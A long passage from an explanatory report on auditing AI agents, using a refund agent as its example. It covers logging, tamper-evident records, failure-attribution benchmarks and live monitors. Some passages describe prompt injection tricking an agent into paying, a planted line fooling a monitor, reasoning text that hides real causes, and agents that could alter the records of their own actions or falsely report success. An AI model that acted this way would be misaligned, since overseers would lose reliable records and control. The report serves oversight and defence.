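For the refund rule, blocking and auditing need the same information. An ordinary gateway can allow or forbid calls to the payment service, but as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes, whether to allow an agent's call usually depends on details such as the amount. A gateway that enforces the 50-dollar rule has to read the amount and look for an approval before it releases the money. Saving both facts takes little more work and lets an auditor check every refund that went through the gateway.

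Nian and colleagues rate this kind of control as only partial support for attribution because it usually records the immediate caller, not the full chain of people and agents behind the call. The shop would still have to record the delegation separately.

How many of the agent's actions the shop should block depends on the harm they could do. The shop might let the agent issue 20-dollar refunds and check them afterwards, since it can afford a few mistakes. It should hold a 5,000-dollar payment until a manager approves it.

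### Legal and moral blame

Suppose the shop has all the fields listed above, and they show that manager 14 approved the 80-dollar refund 40 seconds before the agent paid it. The shop then learns that the customer had lied about the kettle. The fields don't show whether the manager read the order details carefully or clicked "approve" without looking. Zhao lists what an approver understood and who is legally responsible among the things that can't be determined even from complete records. The shop could also record what the approval screen displayed and how long it was open, but that would be only indirect evidence of what the manager understood.

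A record of delegation has a similar limit. If a customer hides an instruction in a message and tricks the agent into paying, the refund still traces to the delegation the agent was using. Mishra and Sharad say that their method attributes actions but doesn't infer whether they resulted from intent, error or manipulation. The record would lead to the head of customer service, who may have set a reasonable limit and been unable to foresee the trick.

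The chain of responsibility in a record lists those who acted or passed on authority, so it can leave out others who share the blame, such as a developer who never connected the approval tool or a director who knew that the agent was skipping approvals and left it running. It also doesn't show how responsibility is divided among the people it lists. To decide whether the shop or the agent's supplier should bear a loss, a court would probably look at their contract and at what each of them knew, much of which is in e-mails and meeting notes.

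Moral blame depends on what people could reasonably have done. A manager who has to review 400 refunds an hour can't check them properly. Whoever set that workload may deserve more of the blame, but the approval record contains only the manager's id.

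## Can the record itself be trusted?

A record of the 80-dollar refund can fail in four ways. The software may never have recorded the refund. The shop may have lost the record. Someone may have changed it. Or the record may be complete and unchanged but give the wrong reason for the refund. Hashes and signatures, the usual protection for a log, mainly reveal changes, so the shop needs other measures against the other three failures.

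### Events that nobody recorded

A record's gaps depend partly on where the recording takes place. Developers can instrument the agent's functions, the points in the harness that all model and tool calls pass through, or the underlying operating system.

| Place | What it can show about the refund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's functions | A call to `issue_refund`, with its arguments | Anything sent by a function that nobody wrapped |
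| Harness | The model's request, the tool call, and what the harness gave the model to read | What a tool does after the harness starts it |
| Operating system | The program that connected to the payment company, and the files it opened | Which agent or customer was behind the connection |

Instrumenting the agent's functions produces readable records because the functions have names people understand. AlSayyad and colleagues' logger works this way and adds ready-made instrumentation for common web, database and cache libraries. If the shop's refund function started a separate script to send the payment, their log would probably show the function but not what the script did.

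In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue for recording in the harness, which also controls what the model reads. In a long conversation, a harness may replace old messages with a summary to save space. If the summary leaves out the 50-dollar rule, the model may issue an 80-dollar refund. A default trace would show the refund but not that the summary omitted the rule.

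Their harness therefore writes a record whenever information moves, for example when it shortens the history, saves something to memory or hands a task to another agent. They compared these records with two simpler kinds on 240 test runs, half of which contained a planted fault:

| Kind of record | Faulty runs detected | Fault-free runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
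| Spans in the style of OpenTelemetry | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Their records, plus checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The gap is so large partly because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults. Several of them, such as an approval that the agent used twice, concern the information that their records add. The test shows that spans can't reveal a fault in a field they lack, but it doesn't measure how often such faults occur. Recording took little time, with a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per record. Shah and Kathrotia leave open the problems of actions that bypass the harness and floods of events that overwhelm the log.

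Operating-system tracing doesn't depend on the agent's developers. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. Some of these programs read the messages between the agent and its model, just before encryption or just after decryption. Others record when the agent starts programs, opens files or connects to other computers. AgentSight then links the model's answers to these actions by checking whether an action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants, followed an answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and used a filename, address or command from the answer.

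A record like this could show that the agent's server connected to the payment company at 14:02, even if nobody had instrumented the refund tool. The tracing slowed three coding tasks by 0.4 to 4.9 percent. But because the tracing reads messages in full, it raises the same privacy problems as content capture, and it can't observe anything inside the payment company.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, point out an important exception to Zheng and colleagues' claim that monitoring at the kernel leaves no system action unobserved. The shop's agent might write refunds to a file, which a separate program reads overnight to send the payments. AgentSight would not connect those payments to the agent, because the program isn't a descendant of the agent's process and acts hours after the model's answer.

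AgentLoupe attaches a label to a file when an agent writes it and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. It slowed three coding tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 percent for AgentSight in the same tests. Bao and colleagues demonstrated the method on only two cases. They haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach the right ones.

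A wrong link can be worse than a missing one. If two agents on the shop's server contact the payment company in the same second, software that matches records by time may attribute the refund to the wrong agent. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) keeps what an agent reported separate from what the operating system observed. It links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one plausible process, and otherwise leaves the link blank. This is sensible, but in the paper's tests, when the record of the right process was missing, the software could still link the command to the wrong process because it was the only candidate left.

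ExecWeave also has a version of its collector for several operating systems. It samples activity at intervals, so it can miss short events. The median increase in running time was between 62 and 409 percent, depending on the task. An organization that wants this kind of evidence would do better with tracing in the kernel.

### Records that the shop lost

Sampling is a deliberate way to lose records. Suppose the shop keeps each trace with probability 0.1, and three improper refunds took place in separate runs:

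```
One particular trace survives       0.1            10%
All three survive                   0.1³           0.1%
At least one of the three survives  1 − 0.9³       27.1%
None survives                       0.9³           72.9%
```

An investigator who needs all three traces, perhaps to find out what the refunds had in common, will almost certainly not find them all. The chance of finding at least one trace reaches 95 percent only after 29 improper refunds. Finding no traces is also weak evidence that no improper refunds occurred, since even after ten of them there is a 35 percent chance that no trace survives.

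These figures assume that the software decides independently whether to keep each trace. If all three refunds took place in one run, they share a trace, and the chance that all three records are kept is 10 percent. If the payment company also keeps 10 percent of its traces and chooses them independently, the shop's and the payment company's records of a refund are both kept only 1 percent of the time.

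The shop can avoid the problem by waiting until each run finishes to decide whether to keep its trace. It could keep every trace with an `issue_refund` span and a tenth of the rest. With default settings, it couldn't keep only the traces of refunds above 50 dollars, because the spans don't include the amounts.

Faults in the telemetry system can also lose records. AlSayyad and colleagues' logger sends spans in batches and falls back to a local file if it can't reach the telemetry store. They designed it so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That suits an agent that searches documents, but if the agent issues refunds, one could go through without leaving any record. For payments, the shop may prefer that the harness contact the payment company only after the telemetry store confirms that it has saved the refund request. However, a logging failure would then stop all refunds.

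### Records that someone changed

A hash chain makes changes visible by tying each record to the ones before it. Software computes a hash from each new record together with the previous hash:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)
```

Here `e_i` is record number `i`, `h_i` is its hash, and `H` is a function such as SHA-256. Even a small change to the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, `h_0`.

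Three refund records might look like this. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

```
e_1   order 5510   20.00   no approval   h_1 = H(h_0, e_1) = 7c1e
e_2   order 5512   80.00   no approval   h_2 = H(h_1, e_2) = a94b
e_3   order 5519   35.00   no approval   h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) = 03df
```

Suppose someone later edits `e_2` to say that manager 14 approved the refund. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets `51c8`, which doesn't match the stored `a94b`. The editor could replace the stored hash with `51c8`, but then the auditor would get `e6a0` for `e_3` instead of `03df`. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every later hash as well.

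Anyone with full access to the log can do that in moments, and the resulting chain is consistent. Deleting the end is even easier, because the first two records still form a valid chain without `e_3`. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that the checks on its own signed log caught altered entries and forged signatures, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

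#### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature makes a rewrite harder. The recording software signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A dishonest employee who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't sign the new version of `e_2`. But the shop has the key, so it could rewrite and sign the whole chain, and a customer who disputed a refund couldn't tell that the records had changed.

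The remedy is outside anchoring, which means regularly giving the latest hash to someone the shop doesn't control. If the payment company received `03df` at noon and the shop later changed the morning's records, the new hash wouldn't match the one the payment company holds. The hash reveals nothing useful about the refunds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, supplies its latest hash so that operators can put it in write-once storage or a transparency log, which is a register that lets outsiders detect changes. Records made since the last anchor don't have this protection.

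Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer adds. Their recorder chains the events, combines every 100 of them into a batch with its own hash, and publishes that hash on a blockchain. They tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions and counted how often their software noticed:

| Change | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With outside anchoring |
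|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only when they affected the last record, because there is no later record to check it against. Batching the records fixes this if the auditor has the genuine batch hash. The last row covers a shop that shows one history to its auditor and another to the payment company. Each version is consistent on its own, so someone has to compare it with an outside copy. The events were synthetic, and the perfect scores assume that the auditor has the evidence needed for each check.

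Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They argue for a public blockchain when the parties haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. A shop and its payment company already have a contract, so they could probably exchange hashes every day instead.

#### Four levels of integrity

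Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels:

| Level | Protection | Effect on the record of the 80-dollar refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change it unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder it, but no hash ties it to other records |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change breaks the links to later records |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the signature without relying on the shop's system |

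The scale doesn't account for outside anchoring, so it can rank two logs in the wrong order. A log that the shop signs with its own key is at level 3, although the shop could rewrite it. A hash-chained log is at level 2 even if the payment company keeps a copy of each day's last hash, which would make a rewrite much easier to detect.

The shop also has to start protecting the log early. Nian and colleagues point out that if the shop signs last month's log today, the signature can't rule out changes made before today. At every level, the shop should keep the log where the agent can't write to it, because an agent that can change files might also change the records of its own actions.

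A hash chain can still allow the shop to erase customers' data. In *aiAuthZ*, each record's hash covers a digest of the data, not the encrypted data itself, so the shop could erase a customer's complaint, keep the digest, and still verify the chain. It could still prove that the agent made a decision at 14:02, but not what the customer had written.

#### What protection costs

Signed records add little delay. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured the delay added by Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run and signs a record of each decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and more than 23.1 milliseconds to 1 percent of calls. At the median delay, Aegis would add about 17 milliseconds, or 0.3 percent, to the 5.1-second refund run, which has two tool calls.

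This figure is the total delay, which includes signing as well as extracting text from the arguments, sending a request to the Aegis server, and checking the call for risks and against rules. Yuan and colleagues didn't time the signature separately, but other measurements suggest that it accounts for little of the delay. The Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds to record an event, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, mostly for verifying signatures. If Aegis ran on a distant server, the network would probably add far more delay than the cryptography.

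### False and missing entries at the source

A chain protects whatever the software wrote, whether or not it was true. If a bug makes the harness record the 80-dollar refund as 8 dollars, the software computes a valid hash from the wrong amount, signs it, and anchors it with the payment company. Every check succeeds, and an auditor would conclude that the refund didn't need approval.

An omission is just as hard to notice. If the harness never records the 80-dollar refund, the 35-dollar one becomes the second record, and its hash is chained directly to `h_1`. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the recorder gives the next number to the next record it receives.

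Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their recorder's goals. Aegis also doesn't cover tool calls that bypass its software. An auditor could check that the gateway was running the published version if it ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work. They also warn that if an attacker takes over the recording machine, nobody can rely on what it writes from then on.

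The shop can compare the refunds in its log with the payment company's list each day. This would reveal missing refunds and wrong amounts, but not missing approvals.

### Working out who wrote what without logs

If a log is lost, the hidden signal described earlier may still show which agent wrote which part of a text. Nian, Cao and colleagues call this method implicit execution tracing in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026). Software uses each agent's secret key to make certain tokens slightly more likely as the agent writes. An auditor with all the keys later slides a 64-token window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

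The method's token accuracy of 82 to 87 percent comes from teams built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agents passed work along a chain, around a central agent or down a tree, with 484 samples for each arrangement and team size. Two ordinary language models using only the text scored 19 to 32 percent. The hidden signal did not significantly change the agents' scores on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

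The much lower figure of 22 to 24 percent comes from a harder test, in which the researchers removed the agents' names and a model had to say which agent had caused a run to fail. With the original names, the model reached only 33 to 54 percent, so the method recovered roughly half of that accuracy. The method helped much less in finding the step where the run went wrong, with accuracy between 4 and 15 percent.

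The signal weakens when someone rewrites the text. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

The method would help little with the 80-dollar refund. It has to adjust the model's token probabilities as the agent writes, so a shop that rents its model would need the provider's help. In the trace shown earlier, the output containing the refund request was also only 35 tokens long, about half of one window.

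### Do reasoning traces give the real reasons?

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shop can save this text with the trace. AlSayyad and colleagues' logger looks for marked passages in the model's output, such as text between "thinking" tags or a field called "plan", and stores them as separate events. It can't extract reasoning that the model doesn't mark. Even when the log accurately records the reasoning the model wrote, that reasoning may not be what led to the refund.

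Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Similarly, the shop's agent might write that it issued the refund because the kettle was faulty, when the deciding factor was the customer's claim to be a friend of the owner.

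Reasoning text seems more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks that required written reasoning. This suggests that a model's stated reasons deserve more trust for complicated work, such as planning a long series of actions, than for deciding on an 80-dollar refund, which it can probably do without writing anything out. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

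The shop may not get the full reasoning anyway. In 2025, DeepSeek's service returned R1's complete reasoning text, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models normally returned summaries instead. A summary might leave out the one sentence about the owner's friend, and the shop would have no way to check.

Some designers of audit records prefer to leave out the model's reasoning. The Agent Flight Recorder stores the action the model proposed but not the reasoning behind it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Their records trace an action back to the pieces of text in the model's context,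 which narrows down the possible influences without relying on the model's explanation.

Leaving the agent's reasoning out altogether seems too strict for investigations. If the agent wrote that regular customers don't need approval, an investigator would know to look for the source of that idea. The text is useful as a lead, even though it can't prove what caused the agent's action.

To test a suspected cause, the shop can remove it and run the agent again. It could repeat the conversation 100 times with the customer's claim about the owner and 100 times without it, using a dummy refund tool. If the agent issued the refund 70 times with the claim and 10 times without, the claim clearly influences the agent, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning text. The shop would need the captured text and access to the same version of the model. Even then, the test would show only how the agent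 tends to behave, and the claim may still have made no difference to the original refund.

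## How reliably can people and models find faults in traces?

Language models are good at finding faults in traces when they have a specific requirement to check, but much worse when they must search a long run for an unknown mistake. In tests from October 2026, one checking system caught 97 percent of planted faults. In other tests that month, the best models identified the step that caused a failure in about half of short runs and two-fifths of long ones.

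People are slow at finding faults in traces and don't always agree. If harmful runs are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Four tasks

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes failure analysis as finding out whether an agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. Researchers usually test this as four tasks. In the example below, the shop has one agent that talks to customers and another that pays refunds. The customer agent falsely tells the refund agent that a manager has approved an $80 refund, and the refund agent pays it.

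| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did the run go wrong? | Yes, nobody approved the refund |
| Finding the step | Which step caused the failure? | The message to the refund agent |
| Naming the agent | Which agent took that step? | The customer agent |
| Classification | What kind of error was it? | An invented fact |

The second and third answers depend on how fault is defined. Many researchers blame the earliest error that led to the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later step if an agent was supposed to catch the error there and missed it, because the run could still have recovered until then. They would blame the refund agent if it had been instructed to verify approvals.

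Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. Only 66 (11.1 percent) contained an action that put the right outcome out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped before finishing. If a retail agent ends a conversation without paying a refund the customer is owed, it could have paid at any point before then, so whoever labels the run has to choose a step by convention. Naagarajan and Streif use the point where the agent gave up.

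### Who&When: finding the agent and the step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. 126 of the runs average 9 steps, and the other 58 are more complex and average 29.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. It read the whole transcript at once, read one step at a time, or narrowed down the location of the fault by repeatedly halving the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best method found the responsible step in 14.2 percent of cases.

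Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these scores in October:

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
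| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Judging by the percentages, the test sets probably had about 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one run on the long set. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so higher scores are probably possible now.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that models detect more faults than they identify in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, as it read the transcripts. The classifier found the right step in 47.6 percent of short runs, while the same model with the best prompt found it in only 14.3 percent. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled runs. It may have learned where in a run the labels tend to fall as well as what a mistake looks like.

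The position of the fault labels can greatly affect accuracy scores. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of the failures in these runs were omissions, so the labels were usually at the end. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did worse than the rule on all three sets.

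Who&When has less of this problem. Always naming the first step is right in about 16 percent of its short runs, and always naming the last step is right in about 12 percent of its long ones. The 2026 scores are far above both figures, so these models are using information from the transcripts. But the benchmark's creators reported a best result below 12 percent for the long runs.

Other researchers have trained models specifically to find faults in traces. *AgenTracer* presents one with 8 billion parameters that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. The model's training data came partly from runs in which software had planted the faults. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses planted faults to build a much larger benchmark, with 12,326 failed runs. Its software replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the fault's location is already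 known. Natural mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones.

### How much of the text does a judge need?

Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues studied its 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21 percent of them, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. An agent's strange answer might come from its own mistake or from a bad instruction that the transcript omits.

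They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs, called TraceElephant, that records both inputs and outputs. Their judge was a model that could search through the trace and look up fields as it needed them:

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs or background on the task and system | 54% | 17% |

The missing information matters much more for finding the faulty step than for naming the agent at fault. When the judge could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the faulty step in 33 percent of cases.

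A default OpenTelemetry trace, which has neither inputs nor outputs, would be harder to judge than any of these.

### Do people agree on the cause?

The scores above depend on the human labels being right. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators had the full trace but sometimes chose different steps. Before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

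*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes, and proposes a benchmark that allows for this. In the refund example, one developer might blame the customer agent's false message, while another might blame the harness, which let the payment go out without checking for an approval. Blaming the harness is probably more useful to the shop, because fixing the harness would also stop other false messages from causing refunds. A benchmark that accepts only one answer for each failure might mark it wrong.

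People agree more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* had annotators classify failures in software engineering tests by source, such as an agent's mistake or a defect in the task. Their agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale. A judge built on GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code and tests to check its hypotheses, reached 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

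### TRAIL: finding every error in a trace

A long run usually contains more than one mistake. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four experts mark every error in 148 traces. They found 841 errors, and 575 of the 1,987 spans had at least one. The traces follow the OpenInference conventions. Agents that research questions on the web produced 117 of them, and a coding agent produced the other 31.

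The errors fall into three broad groups:

- Reasoning errors, such as inventing a tool's result or ignoring an instruction.
- Planning and coordination errors, such as losing track of the goal or repeating a call for no reason.
- System execution errors, such as a failed login or a tool that times out.

Badly formatted output and ignored instructions account for 42 percent of the errors. System errors are rare in the data, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that agents often can't recover from them.

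A judge gets full credit only for naming both the span and the type of error. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this for 18.3 percent of errors in the research traces and 5 percent in the coding traces. Length was part of the problem, since the coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models couldn't process them.

Sauron, a checking system that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) present in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, has since scored higher. It keeps the trace outside the model's context and works in four steps:

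1. One model sends short queries to find relevant parts of the trace.
2. It makes a claim about what happened and says where the evidence is.
3. A separate checker retrieves that evidence and tests whether it supports the claim.
4. Sauron accepts a verdict only if claims that passed this test support it.

| Judge | Research traces: right span | Research traces: span and type | Coding traces: right span | Coding traces: span and type |
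|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| TRAIL's own judge, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

Using a newer model in the original judge made little difference, but a better search method doubled the score for naming both a fault's span and its type. The first row is only roughly comparable with the others because Sanayei and colleagues adjusted how they matched spans. Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $5.70 a trace. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 for each trace, which took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate.

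These scores show how many of the known errors a judge found, but they don't count false reports. Sanayei and colleagues use "joint accuracy" for the share of known errors that the judge found. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for the share of reported errors that are correct. A judge that reported an error on every span could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so TRAIL scores from papers that use different definitions aren't directly comparable.

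### Finding operational faults from telemetry

An agent can also fail because something around it breaks. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise such faults from telemetry. They planted ten kinds of fault in five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates. They ran each application on each of five inputs, once without a fault and once with each kind of fault, producing 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones.

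The researchers removed all signs that the faults had been planted and reduced each span to one line with its identifier, name, kind, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls, and the first few words of its output. A model then ranked the possible faults. The table shows in how many of 25 traces the true fault was among the model's first three choices.

| Fault | What happened | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
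|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returned an error | 24 | 25 |
| Agent timeout | A request to another agent timed out | 23 | 20 |
| Slow tool | A tool answered about 15 seconds late | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong agent | A task went to the wrong agent | 10 | 3 |
| Slow agent | An agent answered about 15 seconds late | 7 | 13 |
| Corrupted output | Software altered a tool's result | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong tool | A call went to a different tool | 3 | 5 |
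| Repeated call | An agent made the same call at least three times | 2 | 6 |
| Bypassed guardrail | A forbidden request went through | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | An oversized response filled the model's input | 0 | 1 |

Random guessing would include the true fault in the top three choices about 7 times out of 25. Both models did much better than that only on the two faults that leave an explicit error in the trace. DeepSeek's first choice was right for 24.8 percent of the faulty traces, and it named both the fault and the affected component in 22 percent. DeepSeek correctly judged 22 of the 25 clean runs to be fault-free, and Qwen 24.

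DeepSeek-v4-pro was the strongest model tested, so the results don't show what the best closed models can do. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first choice changed for 48 percent of the traces, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Complete traces didn't help DeepSeek either. Its first choice was right 21.6 percent of the time, and the test cost 8.6 times as much. Most of the faults here affect times, statuses and destinations, which the short traces already contain. This result doesn't contradict TraceElephant, which compares traces with and without the agents' inputs.

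Ordinary code would be better than a language model at finding some of these faults. Every trace with a repeated-call fault has at least three identical calls, so a simple counter would find all of these traces, though it might also flag harmless repetition. Zhang and colleagues leave tests of such rules to future work.

Other faults are easier to recognise with a normal run for comparison. When Qwen3-14B also had a fault-free trace for the same input, it recognised context overflow 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often. The shop won't have a fault-free version of a real customer's conversation, but it could compare the refund tool's duration with its usual range.

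A comparison didn't help with the bypassed guardrail because the trace contains a "pass" from the guardrail, as it would for a legitimate request. Only someone who knows the rule can tell that the request should have failed. An 80-dollar refund with a false "approved" field would be equally hard to recognise.

### Searching large sets of transcripts

A company with thousands of transcripts can use language models to search them for a type of behaviour, then read the examples the models find. The research organisation Transluce makes a tool for this called Docent. The UK AI Security Institute also analyses transcripts from its tests of agents, instead of relying on scores alone.

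Transcripts can reveal problems that scores don't show. Shah and Kathrotia cite APEX-Harm, an office-work benchmark on which agents often produced a correct document but also did something they had no permission to do. A test that scores only the document would count such a run as a success.

Sanayei and colleagues tested how well Sauron and other judges find hidden problems like these. They took runs of a personal-assistant agent and made 637 pairs, each with a clean version and a version with a planted fault. The faults included false reports of success and shortcuts that passed a test without doing the work.

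| Judge | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full trace | 74% | 7% |

Sauron did especially well at detecting when an agent's action had silently failed to change anything. It compares the trace with the final state of files and accounts, so it can detect when a change recorded as saved is missing. On those faults, the other two judges flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. In the refund case, a judge like those two could accept the refund tool's "success" message even though the customer never received the money.

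These results are much better than Sauron's scores on TRAIL, partly because the task is easier. On TRAIL, Sauron had to look for 21 types of error without access to the final state, and identify the exact span of each one. All the personal-assistant runs came from one model, Opus 4.8, in a simulated environment, so Sauron might do worse on a company's real traces.

The wording of the requirements matters too. In a separate test with 2,586 requirements, Sauron disagreed with human judges on 65, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the requirement. The shop should therefore decide whether its 50-dollar rule applies to each payment or to each order before it has a model check old traces for breaches. Otherwise, the model might pass two 40-dollar refunds on the same order, which a manager would consider a breach.

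### Monitoring agents while they work

A live monitor has less information than an investigator because it has only the steps so far, which don't show whether the agent will correct a mistake later. It also has to be fast. In the test with planted faults, checking a run with Sauron took 30 seconds and cost 21 cents on average. The refund run shown earlier takes 5.1 seconds, so the money would be sent before Sauron finished. The shop could hold payments above 50 dollars until the check is complete and review smaller ones afterwards. At 21 cents a run, checking 100,000 runs a month would cost 21,000 dollars, which is another reason to be selective.

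Naagarajan and Streif tested a much faster monitor, which takes about a millisecond per run. It measures how far an agent's internal activity departs from its activity in successful runs. When comparing a failed run with a successful one, it scored the failed run higher about 79 percent of the time. A language model that judged the same transcripts labeled 99 percent of the runs as failures, which made its verdicts nearly useless. A business that uses a provider's model usually can't run this monitor itself because it can't read the model's internal activity.

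Missing fields also limit live monitors. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor for rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times, so for such rules the monitor could do little more than flag risky kinds of action. With logs like these, a monitor could alert the shop to every refund but couldn't single out the unapproved ones.

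An agent's input can also mislead a monitor. In the same study, one planted line of text caused a simple check on where information came from to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Reading the agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor too, because the reasoning may not give the real cause of an action.

AI companies monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that it monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage.

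### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million runs:

```
Harmful runs       100       × 0.90   =      90 correct alarms
Harmless runs      999,900   × 0.01   =   9,999 false alarms

Share of alarms that are correct      90 / 10,089   =   0.9%
```

More than 99 percent of the detector's alarms are false, even though it classifies 99 percent of runs correctly. This is because 1 percent of the harmless runs far outnumber all the harmful ones.

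The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common bad runs are. The second row below uses Sauron's results on planted faults. The third row uses the internal-activity monitor, set to flag 10 percent of good runs. Naagarajan and Streif report the first two figures in that row, and the third figure follows from them.

| Detector | 1 run in 20 is bad | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
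| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 83% | 48% | 0.9% |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 2% | 72% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Internal-activity monitor | 25% | 6% | 0.06% |

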